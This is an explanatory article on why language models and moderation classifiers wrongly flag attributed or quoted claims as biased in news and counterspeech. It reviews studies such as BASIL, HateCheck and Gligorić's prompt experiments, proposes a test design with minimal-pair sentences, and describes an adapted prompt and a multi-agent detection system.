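Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 7 neutral sentences with the bare prompt and 60 with the explained one. The sentences, the labels and the model were the same, so the prompt almost certainly caused the rise. When the model had to set its own threshold, it flagged hardly any sentences, biased or not.

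Sonnet found 137 of the biased sentences with the explained policy, up from 15 with the bare prompt. The share of its flags that were wrong hardly changed, at 7 of 22 with the bare prompt and 60 of 197 with the explained policy. The second prompt added both the policy and an instruction to count slight violations, and Ahamed and colleagues did not test one without the other, so it isn't clear which caused the increase. The instruction alone might account for much of it.

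The policy itself sensibly recommends attributing opinions, for example by changing "Obama is a hypocrite" to "Critics called Obama a hypocrite". Some of the examples in the last prompt are less helpful for news. One treats "allegedly committed" as a violation, though crime reporters routinely write "allegedly" to avoid declaring someone guilty before a trial. Another replaces "claims to cure cancer" with "is used to treat cancer", which no longer shows that someone is making a claim. A model that applied these examples to a newspaper would flag careful reporting. They did not increase Sonnet's wrong flags here, perhaps because few of the Wikipedia sentences contained such phrases.

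### When better instructions do not help

Bad specification doesn't fully explain the errors, because models given the same prompt and scored against the same labels made different numbers of them. With the explained policy, Claude 3 Haiku wrongly flagged 151 neutral sentences and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 60.

More guidance can also lower a model's score. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 68% to 63% when Banik and colleagues gave it their guidelines, though the two samples differed in size. A version of RoBERTa improved from 13% without guidelines to 42% with them, but fell to 6% when the researchers added examples.

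In the definition study, agreement between people was only slightly higher with long definitions (alpha of 0.40) than with short ones (0.35). But the long definitions only explained the same concept at greater length, and Wessel and colleagues deliberately left out edge cases that might change how people applied it. An instruction not to hold a source's words against the journalist addresses such an edge case, so the study doesn't show that the instruction would fail.

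Gemini's results fit this view less well. Meyer and Roth gave it guidelines that included a rule, with examples, that opinions from third parties count as objective, but it still often mistook a quoted person's opinion for the author's. When they then had Gemini check the labels from their three small classifiers, with an added reminder to watch for quotation marks, its corrections made the labels worse.

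## The view that some flags on accurate reporting are right

A journalist can mislead readers without writing anything false, so a model that flags an accurate sentence is sometimes right. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a healthy young man died two days after a vaccination. The wording is neutral, and the reporter names the man's family as the source. If the newspaper leaves out that doctors found another cause of death, many readers will conclude that the vaccine killed him.

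Stories like this may do more harm than lies. Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts estimated how links on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID vaccine. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered it by 0.05 percentage points per user, while vaccine-sceptical links they had not flagged lowered it by 2.28 points, according to *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a summary from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) attributes the difference to reach, since the unflagged links were less persuasive but far more people saw them. These estimates are for whole links, not sentences, and a link that no fact-checker flagged isn't necessarily accurate. Still, a bias detector that ignored everything true would miss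 a lot of misleading content.

### How often people see slant in facts

Fan, White and colleagues created BASIL to study informational bias, which *In Plain Sight* (2019) defines as tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of someone in the news. An editor can remove lexical bias by changing a few words without changing the meaning, but can remove informational bias only by cutting the information or adding to it.

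BASIL's 300 articles cover 100 events, ten from each year between 2010 and 2019, with one article per event from each of Fox News, the New York Times and HuffPost. Two annotators read the three articles on an event together, without knowing which outlet had published each one. They marked any passage that tended to change a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story. For each passage they recorded the type of bias, its target, whether it helped or hurt the target, and whether it was part of a quotation. They then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

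| | Informational bias | Lexical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Passages marked | 1,249 (72%) | 478 (28%) |
| Passages inside quotations | about 608 (49%) | about 113 (24%) |
| Agreement before discussion (F1) | 0.34 | 0.14 |

*Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) counts 1,623 BASIL sentences with either kind of bias, about a fifth of the total. Van den Berg and Markert (2020) report in *Context in Informational Bias Detection* that 1,221 of these contain informational bias. They also checked the sentences against a standard list of strongly subjective words, and their percentages imply that about 764 of the 1,221 contained no word on the list.

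A model that flagged one of those 764 sentences would be right by BASIL's labels. In a collection that focuses on wording, such as MBIC or BABE, the same flag would probably count as a false positive.

BASIL is good evidence that people often see slant in plain facts, but the low agreement between annotators makes it weaker evidence that any particular passage is slanted. Agreement between each annotator and the final labels was much higher, at 0.70 for informational bias, but the annotators had produced those labels themselves. Fan and colleagues also noticed that annotators sometimes marked a politician's policy as negative bias because they disagreed with it.

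### One emergency, three sets of facts

In February 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency to build a wall on the Mexican border. BASIL's three articles on the announcement each added a different fact.

| Outlet | Fact it added | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Trump had criticized President Obama for using executive action. | Trump is a hypocrite. |
| New York Times | At the same appearance, Trump suggested that he should win the Nobel Peace Prize and reviewed which conservative commentators supported him. | Trump rambles. |
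| HuffPost | Since 2014, many of the people crossing had been Central American children and families seeking protection such as asylum. | Trump wants to shut out people in need. |

The annotators marked all three as informational bias against Trump. None of the additions contains an insult or anything a fact-checker would have reason to object to. The HuffPost sentence doesn't mention Trump, so readers have to make the connection themselves.

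It is also the most debatable of the three labels. People were arguing about whether there was an emergency at the border, and who was crossing is surely relevant to that. When annotators disagreed about whether a detail was relevant, they checked whether another outlet had included it. The rule is sensible, but it counts against a reporter who finds something important that other outlets missed.

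Quotations raise a similar problem. Fan and colleagues see opinionated quotations as a way for news outlets to express their own opinions through someone else. In an article about Michael Bloomberg's attack on Trump's business record, HuffPost quoted Bloomberg calling Trump's business plan "a disaster in the making", and the annotators marked the quotation as biased. But if the attack was the news, HuffPost could hardly have reported it without a quotation like that. The 49% in the table therefore measures how much of the informational bias came from quotations, but not how often journalists chose a quotation to make their own point.

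### Slant in the attribution

A journalist can also slant a sentence through the way it introduces a source. Here are two versions of an invented one:

- **Neutral:** *Cole said Reed had met the developer twice before the vote, and Reed said the meetings were routine.*
- **Slanted:** *Cole pointed out that Reed had met the developer twice before the vote, and Reed claimed the meetings were "routine".*

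Both versions report the same remarks by the same people. A model would still be right to flag the slanted version, because two of its verbs and a pair of quotation marks encourage readers to believe Cole and doubt Reed.

*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) studied edits that Wikipedia's volunteers had made to remove bias. In a sample of 100 edits, 14 involved a verb that affects how true a claim seems. "Say" and "state" are usually neutral. "Claim" suggests that the speaker may be wrong, while "point out" suggests that the speaker is right. "Reveal" takes the truth of the claim for granted. So does "admitted" (not one of the paper's examples), which also implies that the speaker has something to be ashamed of.

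Whether these verbs are biased depends on facts outside the sentence. Recasens and colleagues write that a verb like "reveal" is biased if only one side accepts the claim, but not if reliable sources do. One Wikipedia editor changed "pointed out" to "said" in a sentence about a disputed conspiracy theory. Another changed "states" to "points out" in a sentence reporting a writer's view that slavery was horrible and cruel. By the same reasoning, "admitted" is the right word for a defendant who has confessed in court.

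Quotation marks around a single word can mean that the journalist is reporting the exact wording or that the journalist doubts it. In an article about the Mueller report on Russian interference, Fox News wrote that Democratic candidates were gathering email addresses by putting out "petitions", and BASIL's annotators marked the quoted word. An MBIC sentence saying that transgender advocates "now claim more than 50 'genders'" also uses a doubting verb. Menzner and Leidner report that GPT-4 correctly flagged the sentence, but its explanation mentioned only the word "normal", which appears later.

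Attributing a judgment to unnamed "experts" is another way to slant a report. In an invented example from Fettach and De Bie's codebook for annotators, the economy lost 200,000 jobs "in what experts called a catastrophic collapse". The neutral version gives the jobs lost, the jobs gained and the difference. Readers of the slanted version can't tell who the experts are, or whether others disagree.

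One-sided sourcing is harder to see because it may not show in any single sentence. An article that quoted only Cole, Cole's deputy and a neighbour who dislikes Reed could attribute every remark correctly and still be unfair to Reed.

### Right by accident

The main weakness in the case for trusting such flags is that a model given a single sentence can detect a word like "claimed", but usually can't tell what the journalist left out or whom else they could have quoted. BASIL's annotators had the whole article and two rival ones. Without that context, it may be impossible to tell even which way a sentence leans. The annotators marked a HuffPost sentence about Mike Huckabee's long service as governor of Arkansas as biased in his favour, because it appeared in a report that he was running for president. Van den Berg and Markert observe that a similar fact could count against him in an article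 about older Republicans who had lost touch with younger voters.

A model that flags such a sentence on its own may be right by chance. A program that flagged BASIL's sentences at random would be right about one time in five.

Models do not seem to be good at finding informational bias, which makes it less likely that they flag accurate sentences because they have noticed it. Van den Berg and Markert's RoBERTa classifier, which was given one sentence at a time, found 55% of the sentences with informational bias in quotations but only 28% of those outside quotations. It probably relied on the opinionated language that quotations often contain. A version that was also given other outlets' articles found 61% and 39%, but their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 920 sentences instead of 670. Most of the missed sentences that Joshi and colleagues examined by hand involved omission or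 one-sided sources.

Current models do little better with the whole article. Fettach and De Bie gave six models ten annotated articles, then looked at the passages the models marked as negativity bias, undue reliance on authority or idealizing the past. Only 9% matched a passage the annotators had marked for the same bias, and 61% were in text the annotators had not marked at all. Of the unmarked passages that models had labelled as reliance on authority, 59% contained a term such as "expert" or "according to", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. The annotators often disagreed too, but their F1 for locating passages across all nine biases was 0.49, about twice that of the best model. So these models often seem to flag a passage for relying on authority merely because it cites a source.

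Even a correct flag can come with a poor explanation. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which Breitbart London reported that French police were allegedly helping migrants to avoid British border officers, "according to a people smuggler". MBIC's annotators labelled the sentence biased. A model also flagged it, but its explanation cited Breitbart's known conservative bias and left out the fact that the allegation came from a people smuggler, which is surely the bigger problem. A reporter who relied on that explanation might look for another outlet but still repeat the smuggler's claim.

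### When neutral wording makes a report worse

If journalists rewrite every sentence that a model flags, they may remove accurate information. Menzner and Leidner point out that calling someone's position "racist" can be an unfair attack or an objective description, and that avoiding the word when it is accurate can itself be biased. Recasens and colleagues quote a Wikipedia edit that may have removed accurate information. The original sentence described an engineer "who was coerced into accepting a plea bargain", and an editor changed it to say that he accepted one. If he was coerced, the edit removed the most important fact.

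Adding a second side can also mislead. False balance means giving equal weight to a view that credible evidence doesn't support, as when a report on climate change presents one dissenter as equal to a broad scientific consensus. The 27 bias types that Menzner and Leidner defined include both false balance and cherry picking, which means emphasizing facts that support one view and omitting those that challenge it. A model could therefore flag a report for cherry picking if it leaves out the dissenter and for false balance if it includes the dissenter.

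In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, edit 11 news articles and write a new article on the same topic as each. They chose the original articles mainly to cover human-rights subjects. Six volunteers rated the articles without knowing which ones GPT-4o had edited or written. On the race and gender scales, −3 meant hostility to a group, 0 meant neutrality, and 3 meant support, which could include quoting the people affected.

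GPT-4o tended to move articles towards the middle. The median rating of articles originally hostile to racial minorities rose by 0.75 points after editing and was 1 point higher in the newly written versions. The median for originally supportive articles fell by 0.125 and 0.417 points respectively. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi conclude that the model's neutrality can reduce the presence of relevant voices. Readers also rated edited articles as slightly more factual than the originals, by 0.3 points on average, which raises the worry that polite editing could make misinformation more convincing.

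These results are suggestive at best. Only two of the 20 reported shifts have a p-value below 0.05, and neither concerns race or gender. Some movement towards the middle would happen anyway, because an article that gets an unusually low rating once will tend to get a higher one the next time. The researchers also don't report how many quotations GPT-4o removed, which would test more directly whether voices disappeared. They asked GPT-4o to act as an editor, not to correct flagged sentences, so the results don't show what would happen if a newsroom acted on a bias detector's advice.

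A model also rated the articles. It gave the same score to an article that dismissed sexism and racism as fictional and to one that condemned them. An editor who relied on those scores could tone down the article that opposed prejudice.

### A test for flags on accurate sentences

A flag on an accurate sentence is justified if the checker can identify a choice the journalist made and suggest an equally accurate alternative that steers readers less. If the complaint is that something is missing, the checker must name the missing fact and say where it comes from. Bad news, harsh words from a source, and room for more context don't justify a flag on their own.

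| Sentence | Equally accurate alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reed claimed the meetings were "routine". | Reed said the meetings were routine. | Justified, unless there is evidence that Reed was lying |
| Experts say Reed's housing plan will fail. | Two economists at the local university say the plan will fail. | Justified if the reporter spoke only to those two |
| A healthy man died two days after his vaccination, his family said. | The same sentence, followed by the cause of death that doctors found | Justified if the article leaves out the doctors' finding |
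| "Councillor Reed is a thief," Cole said. | None, if the accusation is news | False positive, unless the article hides something such as an acquittal |
| A court convicted Councillor Reed of theft on Tuesday. | None | False positive |

Fettach and De Bie's codebook makes a similar distinction. A report of a genuinely negative event counts as biased only if it dwells on the harm or exaggerates it beyond what the facts support, and quoting an expert is a problem only if the expert's credentials are used in place of evidence.

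The checker may need only the sentence and some knowledge of the facts to identify loaded verbs and quotation marks that signal doubt. Identifying omissions and one-sided sources also requires the rest of the article and often other outlets' coverage.

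## Do models miss the distinction, or see it and flag anyway?

When a model flags a sentence reporting Cole's remark that Councillor Reed is a thief, it may have wrongly attributed the accusation to the journalist. Or it may have correctly attributed the accusation to Cole and flagged the sentence anyway, because the words are harsh, because its instructions seem to count harsh words from anyone, or because the report really is slanted. Only the first explanation fits the view that models confuse mentioning a claim with making it.

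To tell whether a model misses the distinction or sees it and flags anyway, a researcher must ask it both whether a sentence is biased and whose claim the sentence contains. Gligorić and colleagues asked both kinds of question about counterspeech, and GPT-4 misread whose claim a reply contained more often than it wrongly flagged a reply. The studies of news bias asked for a label and sometimes a reason, but not whose claim it was, so most of the relevant evidence comes from content moderation.

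### Quoting hate in order to denounce it

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short texts for testing hate-speech classifiers. They first interviewed staff at organizations that work on online hate, and one complained that when people quote someone to call that person out, "that will get picked up by the system". The set therefore includes 173 texts that quote hate to denounce it, such as one that calls statements like "[group] are scum" deeply hurtful. Another 141 denounce hate by referring to it, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Five annotators judged each text and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93), so these labels are much more reliable than BABE's.

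The team tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets. The table shows the share of texts each system flagged as hateful.

| Classifier | Hateful texts | Denouncements that quote hate | Denouncements that refer to hate | Neutral texts that name a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | 76% | 73% | 71% | 79% |
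| BERT, second collection | 66% | 67% | 70% | 41% |
| Perspective | 90% | 84% | 82% | 16% |
| SiftNinja | 9% | 20% | 21% | 0% |

Three of the four models flagged denouncements about as often as hate, and SiftNinja flagged them twice as often as hate. The last column suggests that the causes differed. The first BERT model flagged most sentences like "We are a group of Muslims", so its errors on denouncements may have little to do with quotation. Perspective usually didn't flag such sentences, so the name of a group can't explain most of its errors. It must have been reacting to the insult, but it returns only a score, which doesn't show whether it failed to detect the quotation or detected it and flagged the sentence anyway. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs give only indirect insight into causes.

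Commercial services still had this problem in 2024. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them and found that all five flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs. It also found that subject matter strongly affected flagging. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

Current models do far better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent Chinese models on HateCheck in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless ones cleared, was between 95% and 97%. But one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 denouncements that quote hate (16%). Its explanations acknowledged the quotation. One described the insult as "presented as a quotation" but still counted the repetition against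 the writer.

Taken at face value, this means the model saw the distinction and flagged anyway. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for "hateful" or "non-hateful" without defining either. The missing definition probably explains another set of errors. All four models misclassified the same 26 texts, and 24 of these were abuse of people outside any protected group, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck doesn't count such abuse as hate speech, but the prompt didn't include that rule.

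Adding HateCheck's definition had uneven effects. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and one model, Hy4 Preview, then missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants weren't listed. The definition does list sex, but Hy4 still treated hateful statements about women as personal dislike. Wang and Song report only the definition's effect on missed hate, so we don't know whether it would have stopped MiniMax from flagging quotations.

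### How far a reclaimed slur resembles a quoted one

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four moderation models and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. None agreed reliably with annotators from the targeted communities, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

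Chance and Chang's experiment can't show that LlamaGuard 3, Meta's moderation model, recognizes reclaimed slurs and flags them anyway, although a caption in their paper says it treats them as hateful "even where it identifies the surrounding context correctly". The model returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and a hazard category, with no interpretation of the slur, and Chance and Chang counted each "unsafe" as a derogatory reading. The model also put reclaimed and derogatory uses in largely the same hazard categories, which they take elsewhere in the paper as a sign that it doesn't distinguish between them.

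The researchers asked the general-purpose models about each post's context, with eight options that included quotation and counterspeech. GPT-4o chose the same option as the annotators for 35% of the posts, and the other three models did so for 23% to 28%. This suggests that the models often missed the context, but all four are old, and the annotators also found the question hard.

Reclaimed slurs, like quoted ones, can be harmless or hostile depending on who is speaking. But someone who reclaims a slur uses it in their own voice, and it is acceptable because of who they are. A short post may contain no sign of that, whereas a news report usually names the source. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the posts and found that even members of the same community rarely agreed about them, with an alpha of 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur. A model can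 therefore fail on reclaimed slurs because it lacks information that it would have about Cole's remark. The audits show that charged words are hard to interpret in context, but they are weak evidence about how models handle attribution.

### Judging the same text by two criteria

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had models judge the same text under different criteria. One criterion concerned wording and classed a text as unsafe if toxic language was prominent, though a mild or passing quotation didn't count. Another concerned the author's intention and excluded quotation, criticism and reporting.

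On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts that were unsafe by the wording criterion, but its accuracy was only 63% because it flagged so many safe ones. Asked about intention, it was right 91% of the time but caught only a third of the unsafe texts. So it did not over-flag regardless of instructions. (The answer key came from GPT-4.1, which scored features of each text that fixed rules then turned into labels. In a check of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with it 82% of the time on wording and 84% on intention.)

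Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a model got both answers right for the same comment. GPT-5.2 did so for 74% of the comments on which the two criteria disagreed, but for only 46% of those on which they agreed. Both figures are necessary because a model that flagged every comment for wording and none for intention, whatever the comment said, would be right about all those with harsh words and harmless intentions but would fail on all those where the criteria agree.

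### A test for news sentences

*GLiGuard* (2026) lists errors with similarly mixed causes in a model that screens prompts for harmful content. Some involve harmless uses of phrases like "burn it down", in some the model confuses mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm, and some are arguably mistakes in the answer key. Reading through errors afterwards is a poor way to separate causes, because a single sentence often fits several. Writing test sentences in advance to distinguish the causes would work better.

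The sentences should cover every combination of content and form. In this table, the content is charged or plain, and the form is one of four ways a claim can appear in a news report.

| Form | Charged | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted opinion | Reed is a shameless thief. | Reed is a weak speaker. |
| Attributed opinion | Cole said Reed is a shameless thief. | Cole said Reed is a weak speaker. |
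| Asserted fact | A court convicted Reed of theft. | A court excused Reed from jury service. |
| Denial | Cole's claim that Reed is a thief is false, court records show. | Cole's claim that Reed is treasurer is false, council records show. |

Neighbouring sentences are minimal pairs, or nearly so. Adding "Cole said" changes whose opinion it is but keeps the insult, while replacing "shameless thief" with "weak speaker" changes the insult but not whose opinion it is.

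The model should judge every sentence under two definitions, in separate runs:

- **Voice:** a sentence is biased if the journalist gives an opinion in the journalist's own voice.
- **Wording:** a sentence is biased if it contains an insult or a word for a crime, whoever is speaking.

The wording definition is useful here because it makes the answer depend only on content, though it would be a bad rule for a newspaper. The voice definition makes the answer depend only on form. A model that understands both should flag the charged column under the wording definition and the top row under the voice definition. Wessel and colleagues found that definitions change models' ratings more than people's, so the ratings will probably shift a lot, but the test would show whether they shift for the right sentences.

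In a third run, the researcher asks the model whether the claim that Reed is a thief is the journalist's, a source's or nobody's. This question needs a separate run because it could prompt the model to pay attention to attribution when it judges bias.

Each of the four explanations predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Wrong flags under the voice definition | Whose claim, according to the model | Effect of switching to the wording definition |
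|---|---|---|---|
| Models confuse mentioning a claim with making it | Attributed opinions, charged or plain, and charged denials | The journalist's, in the sentences it flags | Flags on charged facts appear, and flags on plain attributed opinions disappear |
| Charged words trigger the label | Charged sentences in every form | The source's, where there is one | Little, because it already flags charged sentences |
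| The task is badly specified | Few, because the definition settles the matter | The source's | Flags spread to nearly all charged sentences |
| Some flags are right | Few here, but more if "said" becomes "revealed" | The source's | No particular pattern |

More than one explanation could be true. If a model correctly attributes "weak speaker" to Cole but wrongly attributes "shameless thief" to the journalist, charged words are causing it to confuse who is speaking.

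### A worked example

All the counts in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher writes 200 sets of eight sentences, each set about a different person and dispute, and a model judges them under the voice definition.

| Form | Charged sentences flagged (of 200) | Plain sentences flagged (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted opinion (correct flags) | 184 (92%) | 130 (65%) |
| Attributed opinion (false positives) | 60 (30%) | 16 (8%) |
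| Asserted fact (false positives) | 44 (22%) | 10 (5%) |
| Denial (false positives) | 50 (25%) | 12 (6%) |

Charged content raises the false-positive rate by 17 to 22 points whatever the form, which favours the explanation based on charged words. Attribution also matters, since adding "Cole said" to a charged opinion cuts the flag rate from 92% to 30%.

Models also wrongly flag charged attributed opinions more often than charged facts (30% against 22%). We would expect a gap like this if models confuse the person being reported with the journalist, because a plain statement of fact has no second speaker. The researcher can check whether the gap is due to chance by pairing the two sentences from each set.

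| | Fact flagged | Fact not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Attributed opinion flagged** | 24 | 36 |
| **Attributed opinion not flagged** | 20 | 120 |

McNemar's test ignores the 144 pairs in which the model gave both sentences the same answer. If form made no difference, the other 56 should split about evenly. With *b* and *c* for the two kinds of mismatch,

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (36 − 20)² / 56 = 4.57,

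which gives a p-value of about 0.03. A gap this large would be fairly unusual by chance.

Now suppose that when the researcher asks whose claim it is, the model gives these answers for the 200 charged attributed opinions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Model names the source** | 48 | 133 |
| **Model names the journalist** | 12 | 7 |

In this invented case, the model mostly sees the distinction and flags anyway. Misreading explains only about 7 of its 60 wrong flags. The model misreads 19 sentences and flags 63% of them, or 12. It flags 27% of the sentences it reads correctly, and at that rate it would have flagged about 5 of the 19 anyway.

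The number of sets needed depends on how often the paired answers differ. For a difference of *d* between two false-positive rates, when a share *q* of pairs get different answers, the number of pairs is roughly

*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *d*²))² / *d*².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs 218 pairs if 28% of pairs differ, as here, or 312 if 40% differ. One person could write that many in a few weeks, but the pairs must be independent. Ten templates with twenty names each would give the model only ten distinct problems to solve. Wang and Song account for this by calculating their margins of error from whole templates rather than individual sentences.

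### What could spoil the result

HateCheck, like BABE, has been public for years, so some of the improvement since 2020 could come from models memorizing the test sentences. A researcher could avoid this by writing new sentences and keeping them private until the test is over.

The model could also pass by treating "said" as a sign of neutrality. To catch this, the set needs a few sentences such as "Cole said nothing, but Reed is a shameless thief", which contains "said" even though the insult is the journalist's own.

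Real news sentences would make the test more realistic, but annotators should see the whole article when they label each one, because a sentence alone may not show who is speaking. The researcher could then give the model each sentence with and without the article to find out how many of its errors come from missing context.

The model's answer about whose claim it is also needs some caution, since a model that can name Cole when asked might not work out the speaker when judging bias. The fall from 92% to 30% in the invented results is better evidence because the attribution changed the verdict.

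A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence still. When Chance and Chang added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to their prompt, the models' explanations used many words from those definitions, and "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. The definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions. MiniMax may likewise have written its remark about the quotation to justify a verdict it had reached in another way. A researcher could test this by keeping the quoted insult, varying only the denouncement around it, and checking whether the verdict changes.

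## What reduces the false positives, and at what cost

A better prompt cut GPT-4's false positives on counterspeech by more than half and made it miss only a few more real cases. Nobody has published a test of the same prompt on news. When the remedies that researchers have tried on news make a system flag fewer neutral sentences, the system usually finds less bias too.

### Teaching the distinction in the prompt

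Gligorić and colleagues started with a plain prompt that defined hateful content (or misinformation) and asked the model to classify a text. They then tried three changes:

- **Examples:** labelled texts, some attacking a group and some rejecting such an attack.
- **Rule:** an instruction that a text is not hateful if it quotes or paraphrases hate speech in order to answer it.
- **Everything:** the rule, definitions of use and mention, and worked examples that first decide whether the writer is using or mentioning the hateful language and only then give the label.

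The table shows GPT-4's results.

| Prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Rule | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Everything | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The hate-speech result is probably based on a small number of errors. The paper's three reported reductions are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests that GPT-4's wrong flags fell from 23 to 4.

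The trade-off also depends on the model. With the full prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of wrong flags on replies to misinformation fell from 22% to about 6%, but the share of real misinformation it caught also fell, from 86% to about 63%. Part of the drop in wrong flags seems to come from the model answering "not misinformation" more often overall.

This success supports two of the four explanations, but the experiment can't separate them. The prompt taught the model to check whether the writer was mentioning a claim or making it, which should help if models confuse the two. It also told the model how to label a mention, which should help if the task was badly specified. The step-by-step reasoning may also have contributed, since the plain prompt allowed only a one-letter or one-word answer and no version tested reasoning alone. The result counts against a strong form of the charged-words explanation,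 because the replies contained the same words under every prompt.

(Anyone who copies the full prompt from the paper should check its last line, which already contains the answer "not hateful". This must be a misprint, because a model given that line would hardly have caught 78% of the hateful posts.)

### An adapted prompt for news

The rule needs changing before it can work on news. It exempts a writer who repeats a claim to reject it, but a journalist who reports Cole's accusation usually neither rejects nor endorses it. The revised version below is untested.

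> Find the sentences in this article where the journalist slants the story. Read the whole article first. Many articles have none, so an empty list is acceptable.
>
> Before you flag a sentence, follow these steps:
>
> 1. Decide who makes the claim: the journalist or a source. If the speaker is unclear, check the earlier sentences.
> 2. If a source makes the claim, judge only what the journalist added, such as a verb that implies the source is right or wrong, a label in the journalist's own words, or quotation marks that signal doubt.
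> 3. If the journalist makes the claim, do not flag it just because the event is unpleasant or the subject is controversial.
> 4. Quote the words that slant the sentence and write an equally accurate version without the slant. If the problem is a missing fact, name the fact and where you found it. If you can do neither, do not flag the sentence.
>
> Examples:
>
> - *"Councillor Reed is a thief," Cole said.* Cole makes the accusation and "said" is neutral. Do not flag.
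> - *Cole revealed that Reed had stolen public money.* Cole makes the accusation, but "revealed" presents it as true. Flag, and suggest "said".
> - *A court convicted Councillor Reed of theft on Tuesday.* The journalist reports a verdict in plain words. Do not flag.
> - *Reed finally bothered to answer questions.* The journalist is sneering. Flag, and suggest "Reed answered questions".

One of the two examples that report what Cole said should be flagged, and so should one of the two that don't. A model therefore can't get all four right by treating every attributed sentence as neutral.

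A new prompt may not help. Meyer and Roth reminded Gemini to watch for quotation marks when it checked other classifiers' labels, and its corrections made the labels worse. A newsroom should therefore test the old and new prompts on a few hundred labelled sentences, and count both the biased sentences each prompt misses and the neutral ones it flags.

### Removing quotations or labelling them

Menzner and Leidner proposed removing quotations to reduce false positives, but left this to future work. It would take little effort, and if it worked, it would support the view that models mistake a source's words for the journalist's. But it would also hide any slant in the choice of quotations, and about half of the informational bias that BASIL's annotators marked was inside quotations. Paraphrased accusations would remain because they have no quotation marks.

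Labelling the claims would avoid both problems. *FactAppeal* (2025) describes a scheme in which annotators mark the factual claims in news articles. For each claim, they record whether the journalist cites a source and, if so, whether the journalist quotes or paraphrases it. A program trained on these labels could identify for a bias detector which claims come from a source, without changing the text.

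The Welsh study is the closest thing to a test on news. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reread passages that a smaller model had flagged. Parry-Jones first tried a dedicated sentiment model for this step, but it couldn't reliably tell the party speaking from the party under attack. Claude was prompted to write its reasoning before its answer and to check its own work. The main analysis began with 15,583 mentions of two parties and cost about $6, because Claude read only the flagged ones. In about 6% of the mentions it kept, Claude judged the more prominent party instead of the one it was asked about.

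However, this step would not stop Cole's remark from being flagged, because it checks whether the harsh language is aimed at the party named. A rival's insult is aimed at that party even if the journalist only reports it. Parry-Jones found biased framing in 15.5% of mentions of Reform UK and 7.5% of mentions of Plaid Cymru. Some of that gap may exist because more of the people quoted attacked Reform. A prompt for finding journalists' bias would have to tell the model to check whether the journalist shares the speaker's view.

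### Making the model prove that a sentence is biased

Joshi and colleagues built a system, MABPD, in which a claim of bias counts for nothing unless it comes with evidence from the text. Three agents read each sentence. All three are the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, with different instructions:

- The **bias agent** gives a bias score from 0 to 1 and marks the phrases it considers biased.
- The **evidence agent** looks for loaded terms and unsupported claims. It has a list of 793 loaded terms, and a protected list of 234 ordinary ones, such as "interest rate", "vaccination" and "polling day", that it must not treat as loaded.
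- The **framing agent** looks for slanted framing, including language that divides people into "us" and "them".

A formula combines the agents' findings into an overall score, with half the weight on the bias agent. If the score is very low and there are no suspect phrases, the system labels the sentence neutral. If the score is high and the other agents' findings don't contradict it, the system labels the sentence biased. All other sentences go to a debate.

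The debate has one round. Each agent gives a verdict, its confidence, up to five phrases as evidence and the best argument against its own view. The system then calculates how much each verdict counts:

weight = role × confidence × evidence factor.

The role weight is 0.5 for the bias agent and 0.25 for each of the others. The evidence factor depends on the verdict and on how many phrases the agent cites.

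| Verdict | No phrases | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sentence counts as biased if that verdict gets at least half of the total weight.

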